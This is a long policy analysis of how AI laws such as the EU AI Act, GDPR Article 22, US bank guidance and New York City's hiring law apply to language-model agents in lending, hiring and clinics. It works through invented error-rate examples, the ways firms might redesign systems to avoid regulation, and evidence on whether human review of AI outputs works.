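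Customers often can't correct the fault themselves. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, objecting to how OpenAI had collected and processed the personal data used to build its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the model may already have the data embedded in it, and that changes to the service wouldn't affect that data.

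Duties that attach to the model also spare small firms. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses only modify existing models and shouldn't face undue burdens for small modifications.

But the supplier doesn't know what its customers are doing. It may rent the same language model to a lender and to an office that allocates parking spaces, and it has no reason to test the model's judgments about overtime unless someone tells it that loans depend on them. The claim that there are few suppliers also fits the largest models best. A threshold that a model with 600 million parameters can meet will also cover many smaller developers.

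### Duties where the harm occurs

The lender chose the 40% limit, decided that overtime counts only if it is stable, and determines whether an officer sees the refusals. The model's supplier controls none of these choices. Duties on models would not have reduced the harm caused by MiDAS or Robodebt, neither of which used a language model.

A Chinese court reasoned similarly about AlienChat, an application built on a language model. Sun and colleagues report that the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material, and blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. This was a criminal case in a different legal system, so it doesn't help interpret the AI Act, but it shows a court separating the model from the application on the facts.

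Placing duties on the system also has a weakness when many companies rent the same model. If a language model underrates taxi drivers' overtime, each of a hundred lenders has to discover this separately, and none of them can retrain the model. A small lender may not have anyone who knows how to look for the error.

Some failures are also hard to attribute to either the model or the system. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren describes how trading algorithms temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. Gardhouse and Oueslati, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, note that the code of practice for model providers acknowledges risks that arise only between agents, but gives no guidance on how to reduce them or on whether model providers are responsible for them. Duties attached to systems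 would also handle these risks poorly if each agent belonged to a different firm.

### What evidence would favour each side

Regulators could test where the duty should fall by running the same thousand loan files through several language models in several harnesses and recording whom each combination refuses. If one language model refused taxi drivers unusually often in every harness, its supplier would be the right party to act. If taxi drivers were refused unusually often in one harness, whichever language model it used, the duty should fall on the firm that built the harness.

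The closest existing evidence is *MedicalHarness*, in which scores depended far more on the language model than on the harness, the software around it. This result favours attaching legal duties to the model, but it covers only average performance on medical tasks and is weak evidence about who would be refused a loan. Scores also depended on how well the model and harness suited each other, so someone has to test the finished combination, and the obvious choice is the firm that assembled it.

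Records of real failures would be more persuasive than test scores. If firms mostly fixed failures by changing instructions, tools or limits, duties on systems would be the better choice. The case for duties on models would be stronger if firms mostly had to wait for a new version of the language model. Providers of systemic-risk models already have to report serious incidents, and providers of high-risk systems will have to do so once their duties apply. These reports will help in deciding between the two kinds of duty only if they identify which part failed and who could fix it.

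## One agent tested against each definition

The question of who should be responsible for an agent arises only if some law covers the agent. Below are three simplified versions of the running example to test against each definition. At the lender, the language model now only reads monthly income from bank statements and no longer judges overtime. Fixed code then declines anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of that income, and the program sends the letter. At the employer, the language model extracts skills from each CV, fixed weights turn them into a score, and a recruiter sees a ranked list. At the clinic, the agent summarises a patient's record and proposes one next step to a doctor.

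The lender's and the employer's language models do little more than copy information, which gives both firms their best chance of arguing that the learned part doesn't matter. The numbers in these examples are invented.

### How 40 misread files lead to four wrong refusals

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 800 of them meet the 40% limit. The language model misreads income in 4% of the files, or 40. If the errors are spread evenly, 32 of those files are from people who qualify. Half the misread figures are 10% too low and half are 10% too high.

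A figure that is 10% too low turns a true ratio of 36% into 40%. Only qualifying applicants whose true ratio is above 36% can therefore lose a loan this way. If a quarter of them are in that band, the number of wrong refusals is:

1,000 × 4% × 80% × 50% × 25% = 4

One of the four applicants wrongly refused earns 3,000 a month and would repay 1,110, a ratio of 37%. The language model reads the income as 2,700, the code calculates 41%, and the program sends a refusal. The model also reads some incomes as too high. If half of the 200 applicants who don't qualify have ratios of 44% or less, two of them get a loan they shouldn't. The other 34 misreadings don't change any result. The lender sends 202 refusals, of which four are wrong.

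The same error rate can do much more damage if the language model misses payments from a second employer and so halves the applicant's recorded income. Anyone with a true ratio above 20% could then be wrongly refused. If all 32 errors are of this kind and three quarters of the qualifying applicants have ratios above 20%, the lender wrongly refuses 24 people, all of whom have two jobs.

A test of the code would find no errors, because the code divides correctly every time, while a test of the language model would find 40. To find the four errors, or the 24, someone has to run real files through the whole program and compare the letters with the correct results.

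### The loan program: exempt parts, covered whole

Neither part of the program is a model under the US banking agencies' definition. The agencies exclude the language model as generative AI and the division as simple arithmetic. The combined program isn't a model either, because nothing else in it rests on statistical, economic or financial theory. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for banks to assess risk "in aggregate", including interactions among models. But that covers only combinations of models, so it doesn't cover a misread income that crosses a fixed limit.

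Taken alone, the extraction has a good claim to exemption under the EU AI Act as a narrow procedural task, and the 40% rule has one as ordinary software. But the income figure feeds into a decision about an individual, and the European Commission assesses "split architectures" as a whole in its draft guidelines to prevent circumvention. The law firm Freshfields also reads the exception as limited to genuinely separable components.

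This probably makes the program high-risk, but that is an inference, because the passage doesn't mention an AI system joined to ordinary code. The lender could argue that its AI only reads, and that the calculator, which does the evaluating, isn't AI. Whether the program profiles applicants also depends on whether the calculator counts as part of the AI system.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) anticipated the lender's argument in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They call it "reverse AI washing", where a firm puts a layer of rule-based software on top of an AI system and claims the exclusion for traditional software. One of their examples is AI that prepares input for later rules, as the lender's does. They recommended that lawmakers close this loophole. The Commission's draft guidelines, published a year later, would close most of it if the passage survives in the final version. Although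 the guidelines won't be binding, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers the draft a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach.

Article 22 of the GDPR is simpler to apply because it concerns the decision, not the software. The program as a whole refuses people without human involvement, even though the language model alone does not. The program therefore makes automated decisions today, whatever the lender calls its components.

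### The job program: a score that people designed

The Commission's draft includes an example similar to each half of the job program. It exempts a tool that organises information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It classifies a tool as high-risk if it compares candidates with a job description and produces scores or a shortlist, even though recruiters can override it.

The employer's agent uses a language model for the same job as the exempt tool and ranks candidates with hand-written weights. The exemption probably no longer applies once the extracted skills feed into the score, for the same reason as in the lender's case. The European Commission also reads "evaluate candidates" broadly enough to cover a system that "appreciably influences" the decision. Published legal analyses reach the same conclusion. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk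 AI*, tells employers that a tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Nannini and colleagues treat an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates as high-risk regardless of how its provider describes the technology.

The recruiter's choice may depend heavily on the extraction step. Suppose 200 people apply and the recruiter opens the top 20 CVs. Each of four skills earns 5 points, and each year of experience earns 1 point, up to 10. An applicant with all four skills and six years' experience scores 26 and comes 12th. If the language model misses one skill because the CV describes it in unusual words, the applicant scores 21 and falls to 50th, so the recruiter, who chooses every interviewee, never opens the CV.

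New York City's law is harder to apply because it requires both a listed technique and a simplified output, such as a score. Neither half of the program meets both requirements alone, because the language model comes from machine learning but only extracts text, and a person chose the weights that produce the score. The whole program does meet both, since its score depends on the text the model extracts. The law's term "computational process" fits the whole program better than either half, though that is an inference from the wording. The employer could still argue that it doesn't give the score more weight than its other criteria.

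Whether Article 22 applies is also uncertain. Nannini and colleagues list it among the rules that apply to recruitment agents, but their agent also drafts the rejection emails. When a recruiter chooses from the list, whether the article applies depends on how closely recruiters follow the list.

### The clinic program: a summary and one next step

The Commission exempts one kind of AI summary. In its example, a system summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The system is exempt because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information.

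The clinic can't rely on this example if its program is a medical device. The exemptions in Article 6(3) apply only to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit, recruitment and public benefits. AI in a medical device is high-risk under Article 6(1) if an outside body must assess the device. The same summary could therefore be exempt in a benefits office but part of a high-risk system in a clinic.

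The proposed next step clearly has a medical purpose, so the program is a medical device in the EU. Such a device is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it needs outside assessment, but not otherwise, so Nannini and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they list clinical agents as high-risk "by definition".

In the United States, giving a single recommendation also makes the program a device, though it may qualify for the FDA's enforcement discretion if the doctor can review the basis for the advice. That review could be weak here, because the doctor might check the proposal against the agent's own summary. If the language model leaves an old penicillin reaction out of the summary and then proposes a related antibiotic, the summary will show no conflict. Links to the original record would give the doctor a better chance of noticing the reaction.

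### The results together

The table applies each definition to the whole program and leaves out separate exemptions for particular firms or kinds of data. A dagger (†) marks an inference from the wording of the law. The other cells are based on an explicit limit in the law, a regulator's example or a published legal analysis.

| Definition | Loan | Job application | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Out: generative AI and arithmetic excluded | Out: not a bank | Out: not a bank |
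| UK and Canadian bank guidance | In†: output needn't be an estimate | Out: not a bank | Out: not a bank |
| EU AI Act, high-risk | In†: whole program assesses credit | In: ranks candidates | In: device, if an outside body must assess it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In: nobody takes part | Disputed†: depends on reliance on the list | Out†: doctor decides |
| California privacy rules | In†: nobody takes part | Disputed†: depends on what the recruiter reviews | Out†: doctor decides |
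| New York City, Local Law 144 | Out: hiring and promotion only | Disputed†: depends on the score's weight | Out: hiring and promotion only |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | In†: output settles the refusal | In†: ranking affects the outcome | Disputed†: treatment advice may not be a covered decision |
| California civil rights regulations | Out: employment only | In†: helps a person decide | Out: employment only |
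| US device law | Out: no medical purpose | Out: no medical purpose | In†: one recommendation, though the FDA may not enforce |
| EU device law | Out: no medical purpose | Out: no medical purpose | In: advises on a patient's care |

Of the American definitions in the table, only California's and Colorado's cover the loan program. In any other state, the lender would have to look to general law.

In the EU, by contrast, two laws can apply to the same program at once. The loan program comes under Article 22 of the GDPR now and probably under the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027. The clinic program comes under device law and, later, the AI Act. The job program comes under the AI Act and perhaps Article 22.

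The loan program is covered by both Article 22 and the AI Act. Article 22 lets a refused applicant contest the result, which can correct that applicant's file. The AI Act requires the provider to test the system, which could reveal that most of the wrongly refused applicants have two jobs. The maker of the clinic's system faces more duplication, since both medical device law and the AI Act require a quality management system. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft standard for the AI Act lets makers integrate the quality management system they already have for medical devices instead of running a second one.

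Escaping one law is also less useful when others overlap with it. The European Commission points out that an employment system exempt from the high-risk duties may still be subject to obligations under the GDPR or the Platform Work Directive.

### Why a developer might redesign

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. A firm can save much of that if a small change takes its product out of scope. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its aim. As a precedent, they describe seed producers who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to cause mutations. The resulting crops had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified.

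Their examples for AI are mostly hypotheses. In 2025 they found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which is unsurprising because the high-risk duties hadn't begun to apply. So we can say which redesigns the definitions leave open, but not how many firms use them. A redesign most clearly defeats a law's aim when the same people still receive the same refusals, rankings or advice.

### Exclusion by name

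A US bank could try to bring a conventional scorecard within the exclusion for agentic AI by having an agent call the scorecard as a tool and pass on the result. Every applicant would get the same answer as before, and the bank could describe the whole system as an "agentic AI" model. The guidance probably still covers the scorecard, because the agencies confirm in the same footnote as the exclusion that their principles apply to traditional statistical models. But they don't discuss a traditional model inside an agentic one.

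This redesign would take some engineering time and add a small fee for each file. It could save a lot, since validation and documentation under the 2011 guidance required heavy investment, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). But a bank that wants to validate less hardly needs the redesign, because examiners no longer criticise banks merely for departing from the guidance.

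The AI Act's exclusion for financial fraud detection matters more. The Commission accepts in its draft that a fraud detection system falls outside the credit entry even if the lender also uses its output to assess creditworthiness. One of the draft's examples is a tool that detects altered bank statements. A lender could therefore present its statement reader as a forgery detector that also returns an income figure.

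The lender would have to make fraud detection the system's main purpose. A program that reads every statement mainly to apply the 40% rule shouldn't qualify. To make the claim credible, the lender would need to build a working fraud detector and keep its sales material, instructions and technical documents consistent with that purpose. The system might still refuse the same applicants.

### Division into exempt parts

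An engineer could probably split the loan program in a few days by running the language model and the calculator as separate services. The lender could even buy them under separate contracts, and no applicant would notice the split. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on complexity, warns that firms may split up high-risk systems to avoid regulatory thresholds without materially reducing harm.

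The split makes no difference under the US bank guidance, which already excludes both parts. It also fails under Article 22, since the applicant is still refused without a person making the decision. In New York City, the employer could argue that neither half of the job program meets the whole definition.

The Commission's draft would defeat most attempts to avoid high-risk status under the AI Act. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the draft to mean that dividing a system into modules won't avoid that status and that firms must assess orchestrated systems from end to end. The lender's only remaining argument is that it has one AI system and a non-AI calculator.

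A lender could make the language model separable by giving its figures to an officer who checks them against the statements and makes an independent assessment. That would probably satisfy the draft, but the officer might also catch some of the four wrong refusals, which would change the outcome for those applicants. The officer would have to spend time on all 1,000 files.

### Output in the wrong form

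Some definitions require a number, score or similar result, so a developer could try to avoid them by making the program write prose. The job program might give the recruiter a paragraph on each candidate instead of a ranking. If every strong candidate's paragraph began with "meets all four requirements", recruiters would soon use the phrase as a score. The employer could claim it no longer uses a simplified output under New York City's law, although the city could reasonably call the phrase a classification.

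This change takes little work if recruiters can filter by the stock phrase, but then the claim is weak. The claim is stronger with real prose and no filter, but somebody has to read 200 paragraphs.

The AI Act leaves less room for this approach. The European Commission accepts that a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and that a candidate evaluation can be a qualitative judgment. Even sorting documents into "useful" and "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. Software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the recruitment entry, but it would no longer do what the employer wants.

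A less obvious way to change the output is to set a price. The Commission excludes AI systems that only set the price of credit, even if they rely on data from a credit assessment. Instead of refusing people above the 40% limit, a lender could quote them an interest rate that almost nobody would accept, which for most applicants would amount to a refusal.

The lender would still need some way to assess applicants' income, and the Commission treats a system that combines credit assessment and pricing in one process as high-risk. The redesign would therefore work only if a separate system did the assessment, and that system would also have to be classified. The redesign would also oblige the lender to make the loan if a desperate applicant accepted.

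At the clinic, the maker could have the program list three options instead of one, which might take it outside the US device definition if it met the other criteria. But if the program dismisses two of the three, the doctor receives much the same advice with a few extra lines.

### No stated purpose

The clinic program's maker could delete every reference to patients from its website and sell the same code as a general document assistant. Doctors could still upload records and ask for a next step. The change would require almost no engineering, but the maker could no longer advertise to clinics, explain how to use the product safely with patients or point to clinical studies.

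For uses in Annex III, such as credit and recruitment, this approach can backfire, because the European Commission counts a high-risk use as intended if the provider leaves it open. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. The provider has to state the limits clearly and consistently across all its materials.

That rule may not help at the clinic. Annex III covers eligibility for public healthcare and the handling of emergency calls, but it has no general entry for treatment advice. AI that gives such advice usually becomes high-risk only if it is part of a medical device, and EU law defines a medical device by the manufacturer's stated purpose. A general assistant with no medical claims could therefore fall outside device law, and so outside the high-risk rules. This is an inference from how the two laws fit together, and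 a court might still treat the assistant as a medical device if it had obvious clinical features.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the AI Act's reliance on a fixed intended purpose its "foundational flaw", because agents choose paths that nobody programmed. This criticism fits a general assistant with many tools better than these three programs, which each have an obvious purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly objects to the Act's assumption that a system's risks stay relatively stable after release. If a general assistant gains access to patient records a year after launch, its risks change even if its maker never edits the description.

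### Nominal human approval

The lender can also have an officer approve the calculator's result before the letter goes out. Yew and colleagues call this a human "veneer" and suggest that firms might use it to argue that a program lacks the autonomy an AI system needs. That argument is weak because the European Commission requires so little autonomy. The officer's approval also doesn't take an AI system out of the high-risk category, because in the Commission's view human involvement can't change a system's purpose. It can only help to show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system improves work a person has already finished.

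Approval matters more under Article 22 and California's privacy rules, which cover the loan program because nobody takes part in the refusal. An officer's approval would change that only if it involved more than a click. But an officer who spends 30 seconds on each of the 202 refusals needs about 1 hour and 40 minutes, while one who spends 15 minutes rereading each applicant's statements needs more than 50 hours. The quick review would probably leave all four wrong refusals in place, yet the lender's records could show "approved by loan officer" after either one.

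## Whether human approval should take a system out of scope

Careful review by a loan officer takes the loan program outside Article 22 of the GDPR and California's privacy rules. New York City's hiring law has a looser test, and an employer can avoid the law by giving a score no more weight than its other criteria. Colorado's law and California's civil rights regulations apply even if a person makes the final decision.

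### Why a person's decision might be enough

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons for preferring human review: people can adapt to circumstances, someone is accountable for the result, and an applicant can challenge the reasoning. A person can also catch errors that the code can't. If the language model misses an applicant's second job, an officer looking at the bank statement may notice the other employer's payments within seconds.

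Another argument for taking reviewed programs out of scope is that it gives lenders a reason to keep paying officers for careful review. That review costs money, and a lender with the same legal duties either way may cut it.

The exemption also excludes minor tools. A recruiter who uses software to roughly sort CVs and then reads them all arguably doesn't need an annual audit of the software.

An exemption for human approval may cover nearly everything. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. If that figure is about right, a law limited to decisions without human involvement would miss most hiring software, including software that recruiters almost always follow. The exemption also gives companies an incentive to do only the minimum review a regulator will accept.

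### What people do with a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 people online to screen candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and got usable data from 528. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check.

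Participants did the first round alone and the next three with simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were balanced, some were moderately biased, and some favoured only one group. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs. Participants had to choose three people, so one group nearly always made up the majority of their choices. The table gives the results for the eight well-paid jobs.

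| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. The 90% figure overstates the AI's influence because about half of the participants would have favoured the white candidates anyway. If some participants always followed the recommendation and the rest chose as they would have alone, about 80% always followed it.

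Distrust of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. In an exploratory analysis, participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when severe bias matched common racial stereotypes, but their choices shifted by about 49% when it went against those stereotypes.

Some participants took a test of unconscious associations, much like those used in workplace bias training, before screening candidates. They were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. This was only a trend, because none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

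The experiment probably exaggerates how readily a recruiter would accept a bad recommendation. The AI chose among equally qualified candidates, so participants lost nothing by following it, and most of them had little or no hiring experience. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we can't tell how many people would have noticed an outright mistake.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in a clinical trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial was small, but its participants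 were professionals working on questions with right answers.

### When people and software do better together

The best evidence for combining people and software comes from breast cancer screening. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported results from MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as usual. In the other, software rated each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the group with AI support, without a significant increase in false alarms, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

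The trial shows that a system with a person in charge can outperform people working without AI, but not how much the radiologists contributed, because it had no group in which the software decided alone. The radiologists were experts looking at the original image, and the software directed their time to the cases most likely to need it. A recruiter with a ranked list and one minute per CV has none of these advantages.

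Human involvement went badly in Michigan, where 44% of the fraud findings that staff took part in were wrong.

These results suggest that legislators shouldn't assume a benefit just because a human reviewer is present, but they don't show that human approval is generally worthless.

### New York employers decide whether the law covers them

The scope of Local Law 144 depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the bias audits and notices that the law requires employers to provide. They searched in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

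| Employers checked | Number | Bias audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The figures don't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a public audit broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether it uses a tool that requires one. An employer may have no such tool, or may give other criteria as much weight as the tool's score, which puts the tool outside the law. It may also never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Notices are even harder to count, because employers may send them directly to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply, "null compliance."

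They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Another had published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Some told applicants that they didn't rely "solely" on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It is also three years old, and more employers may have published audits since.

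Even the published audits may give too favourable a picture. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market fail this test, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An unfavourable audit could help an applicant sue, so an employer has a good reason to conclude that its recruiters, not its software, make the decisions.

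The law limits employers' discretion over whether they are covered, because the city can disagree with an employer and impose penalties, but in practice that limit depends on whether the city checks. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) overstates the legal position when it describes this discretion as "unfettered".

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective".

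The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and public posting. (Timko and Schmidt's firm advises employers on such audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

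Both reviews leave the question of scope largely unanswered. All 32 companies were already known to have published bias audits, so the sample left out the employers that matter most here, those that use a scoring tool and have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. The 17 potential violations show that even employers that published audits may have broken the law, and that the department missed most of these cases.

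The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to know they have grounds for a complaint, since only the employer knows how much the score counted.

The department lacked the expertise to challenge employers on its own. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had arranged for technical help from another city office, but *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department didn't consistently use that help to determine whether a tool was covered.

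In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and blamed its limited enforcement on a lack of resources. It fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the department had this power and rarely used it.

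Enforcement may be about to change. Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI in a speech that autumn, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. But as of 5 December 2026, the department doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144 since the audit.

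Connecticut uses a different test. Cunningham and Witt report that under a law taking effect in October 2027, employers must give notice if a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. As in Colorado, the score needn't outweigh every other criterion. But employers would still judge for themselves how much a score mattered, and the law requires no bias audit that an outsider could look for.

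### What makes approval count

Regulators who give human review legal effect mostly agree that a signature isn't enough, but they differ on what the reviewer needs and what effect proper review has. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, and the others still apply after it is fulfilled.

| Rule | What the reviewer needs | Effect of proper review |
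|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and all the relevant data | The article no longer applies |
| California privacy rules | Ability to interpret the output, other relevant information and authority | The definition no longer applies |
| US device law | The basis for the recommendation, and time to review it | The software may not be a device, if it meets the other criteria |
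| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The primary evidence, without defaulting to the output | The law still applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understanding of the system's limits, awareness of automation bias, and power to override or stop it | The Act still applies |

Most of these conditions describe what a reviewer can do. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment could have met California's conditions fairly easily, because they understood a simple recommendation, could see every CV and made the final choice. They still reproduced the AI's bias. Authority and information may be necessary for meaningful approval, but they don't guarantee it.

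Regulators specify review time less than any other condition. The FDA accounts for it by treating software for urgent decisions as a device, but neither the California rules nor the European guidance on Article 22 sets a minimum. A fixed minimum would be crude, since an officer can check one income figure faster than a recruiter can assess a career. A regulator could instead ask the firm to show that its reviewers have time to open the original documents, and to keep records of whether they open them.

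A reviewer also needs to be free to disagree. If a manager questions every override but never an approval, a reviewer with full formal authority will soon learn to approve. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) argues that little regulation deals with threats to individual autonomy, which would include this kind of pressure on a reviewer.

### An agent that takes many small steps

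The reviewers in these experiments each had one recommendation to accept or reject. A model-directed agent may make dozens of choices before it recommends anything. Suppose the lender lets its language model choose the steps, and the model takes 20 for each loan file. It decides which accounts to open, which deposits to count as income, whether to request another document and when to stop.

If each step has a 1% chance of an error that affects the file, and the errors are independent, the share of files with at least one is:

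1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Out of 1,000 files, about 180 would contain an error, although many of these errors wouldn't change the decision. An officer who sees only the final ratio and the word "refuse" has almost no chance of finding them.

The lender could require approval at every step, but at 15 seconds per approval and about 20 approvals per file, 1,000 files would take about 83 hours. A step such as "Open the second statement" is also easy to approve, but the officer would learn almost nothing from it about whether the applicant will get the loan.

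Some errors are omissions, which never appear as a step for anyone to approve. If the agent doesn't ask for payslips from an applicant's second employer, the officer could discover the omission only by starting from the applicant's documents and working out what the agent should have looked for.

Human approval can be meaningful, but the lender has to design the process for it. The natural place for approval is just before a step that is hard to undo, such as sending a refusal or transferring the loan money. The loan officer then needs the original statements, a list of the documents the agent did and didn't use, and enough time to reach a different answer. This is feasible for a loan, but much less so for an agent that answers thousands of customers a day, or one whose early choices determine which applicants a person ever sees.

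A law that exempts any agent with a final approval step would be a poor fit for the loan agent. The exemption would be easier to defend if it applied only when the firm could prove to the regulator that the reviewer can reconstruct the decision from the evidence.

### Measuring whether review works

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is an obvious measure but hard to interpret on its own. If four of the lender's 202 refusals are wrong, a perfect officer overrides those four, or about 2%. An officer who reverses four refusals at random has the same override rate but probably corrects none of the errors.

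Two other rates are more informative: the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the share of right outputs that they change to wrong ones. To calculate either, the lender has to know which outputs were wrong. Later repayment can't fully show this, because applicants who didn't get a loan had no chance to repay it. Someone can check the income figures, though, by recalculating them from the bank statements.

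Real errors may also be too rare to study. At four wrong refusals per 1,000 files, the lender would need about 25,000 files to find 100 of them. It could instead put known errors into the officers' queue and correct them before any letter goes out. If officers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The officers shouldn't know which files contain planted errors, or they will review those files more carefully than usual.

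To find out whether review improves on the software, a regulator could have firms randomly assign files to three groups. The program would decide alone in the first, a person would review its output in the second, and a person would decide without seeing the output in the third. An independent panel would check a sample from each group against the original documents and correct any mistakes before they reached an applicant. If the reviewed decisions were clearly more accurate than the program's own, and reviewers corrected most of the serious errors, there would be a good case for lighter duties on firms that could show similar results. If the first two groups had nearly the same errors, the exemption would protect firms without helping applicants.

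New York City could start with a simpler step, comparing the tool's selections with those recruiters make after seeing its output. Its bias audits measure only the tool's selections. Suppose a tool selects 50% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.7. If recruiters then invite 40% of all the men who applied and 28% of the women to interview, the ratio is still 0.7, and their review hasn't reduced the disparity. If they invite 35% and 33%, the ratio rises to about 0.94. Employers that already collect applicants' sex for the audit could calculate the ratio for invitations from their own interview lists.

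## Whether general laws catch what the definitions miss

A person wrongly refused a loan can sue without first showing that the lender used a model, an AI system or automated decision-making. American credit law applies whether a language model or a loan officer made the decision, and discrimination and product liability law similarly apply regardless of the technology. If these laws already cover the harmful cases, gaps in the definitions matter much less.

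US financial regulators mostly work on the assumption that general laws catch what the definitions miss. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2025 that the regulators oversee AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and examinations, according to PYMNTS. The table shows how much the main general laws could help the people in the three running examples.

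| Law | What it catches | Who can enforce it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Refusals without specific reasons, and discrimination | Applicants and federal agencies | After the refusal |
| Employment discrimination law (US) | Unlawful discrimination in hiring | Applicants and a federal agency | After the rejection |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Reports on people that one firm supplies to another | Applicants, federal agencies and states | Before and after |
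| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Injury, damaged property and lost data | Injured people | After the harm |
| Bank supervision (US) | Unsafe practices and breaches of law | Examiners | Before, if examiners find the problem |

### Credit: reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must give specific reasons or explain how to get them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, the reasons must be the ones the lender actually relied on, and saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in 2022 that there is no exception for software the lender can't explain. A lender that lets a language model judge applicants directly therefore has to find out why the model refused someone.

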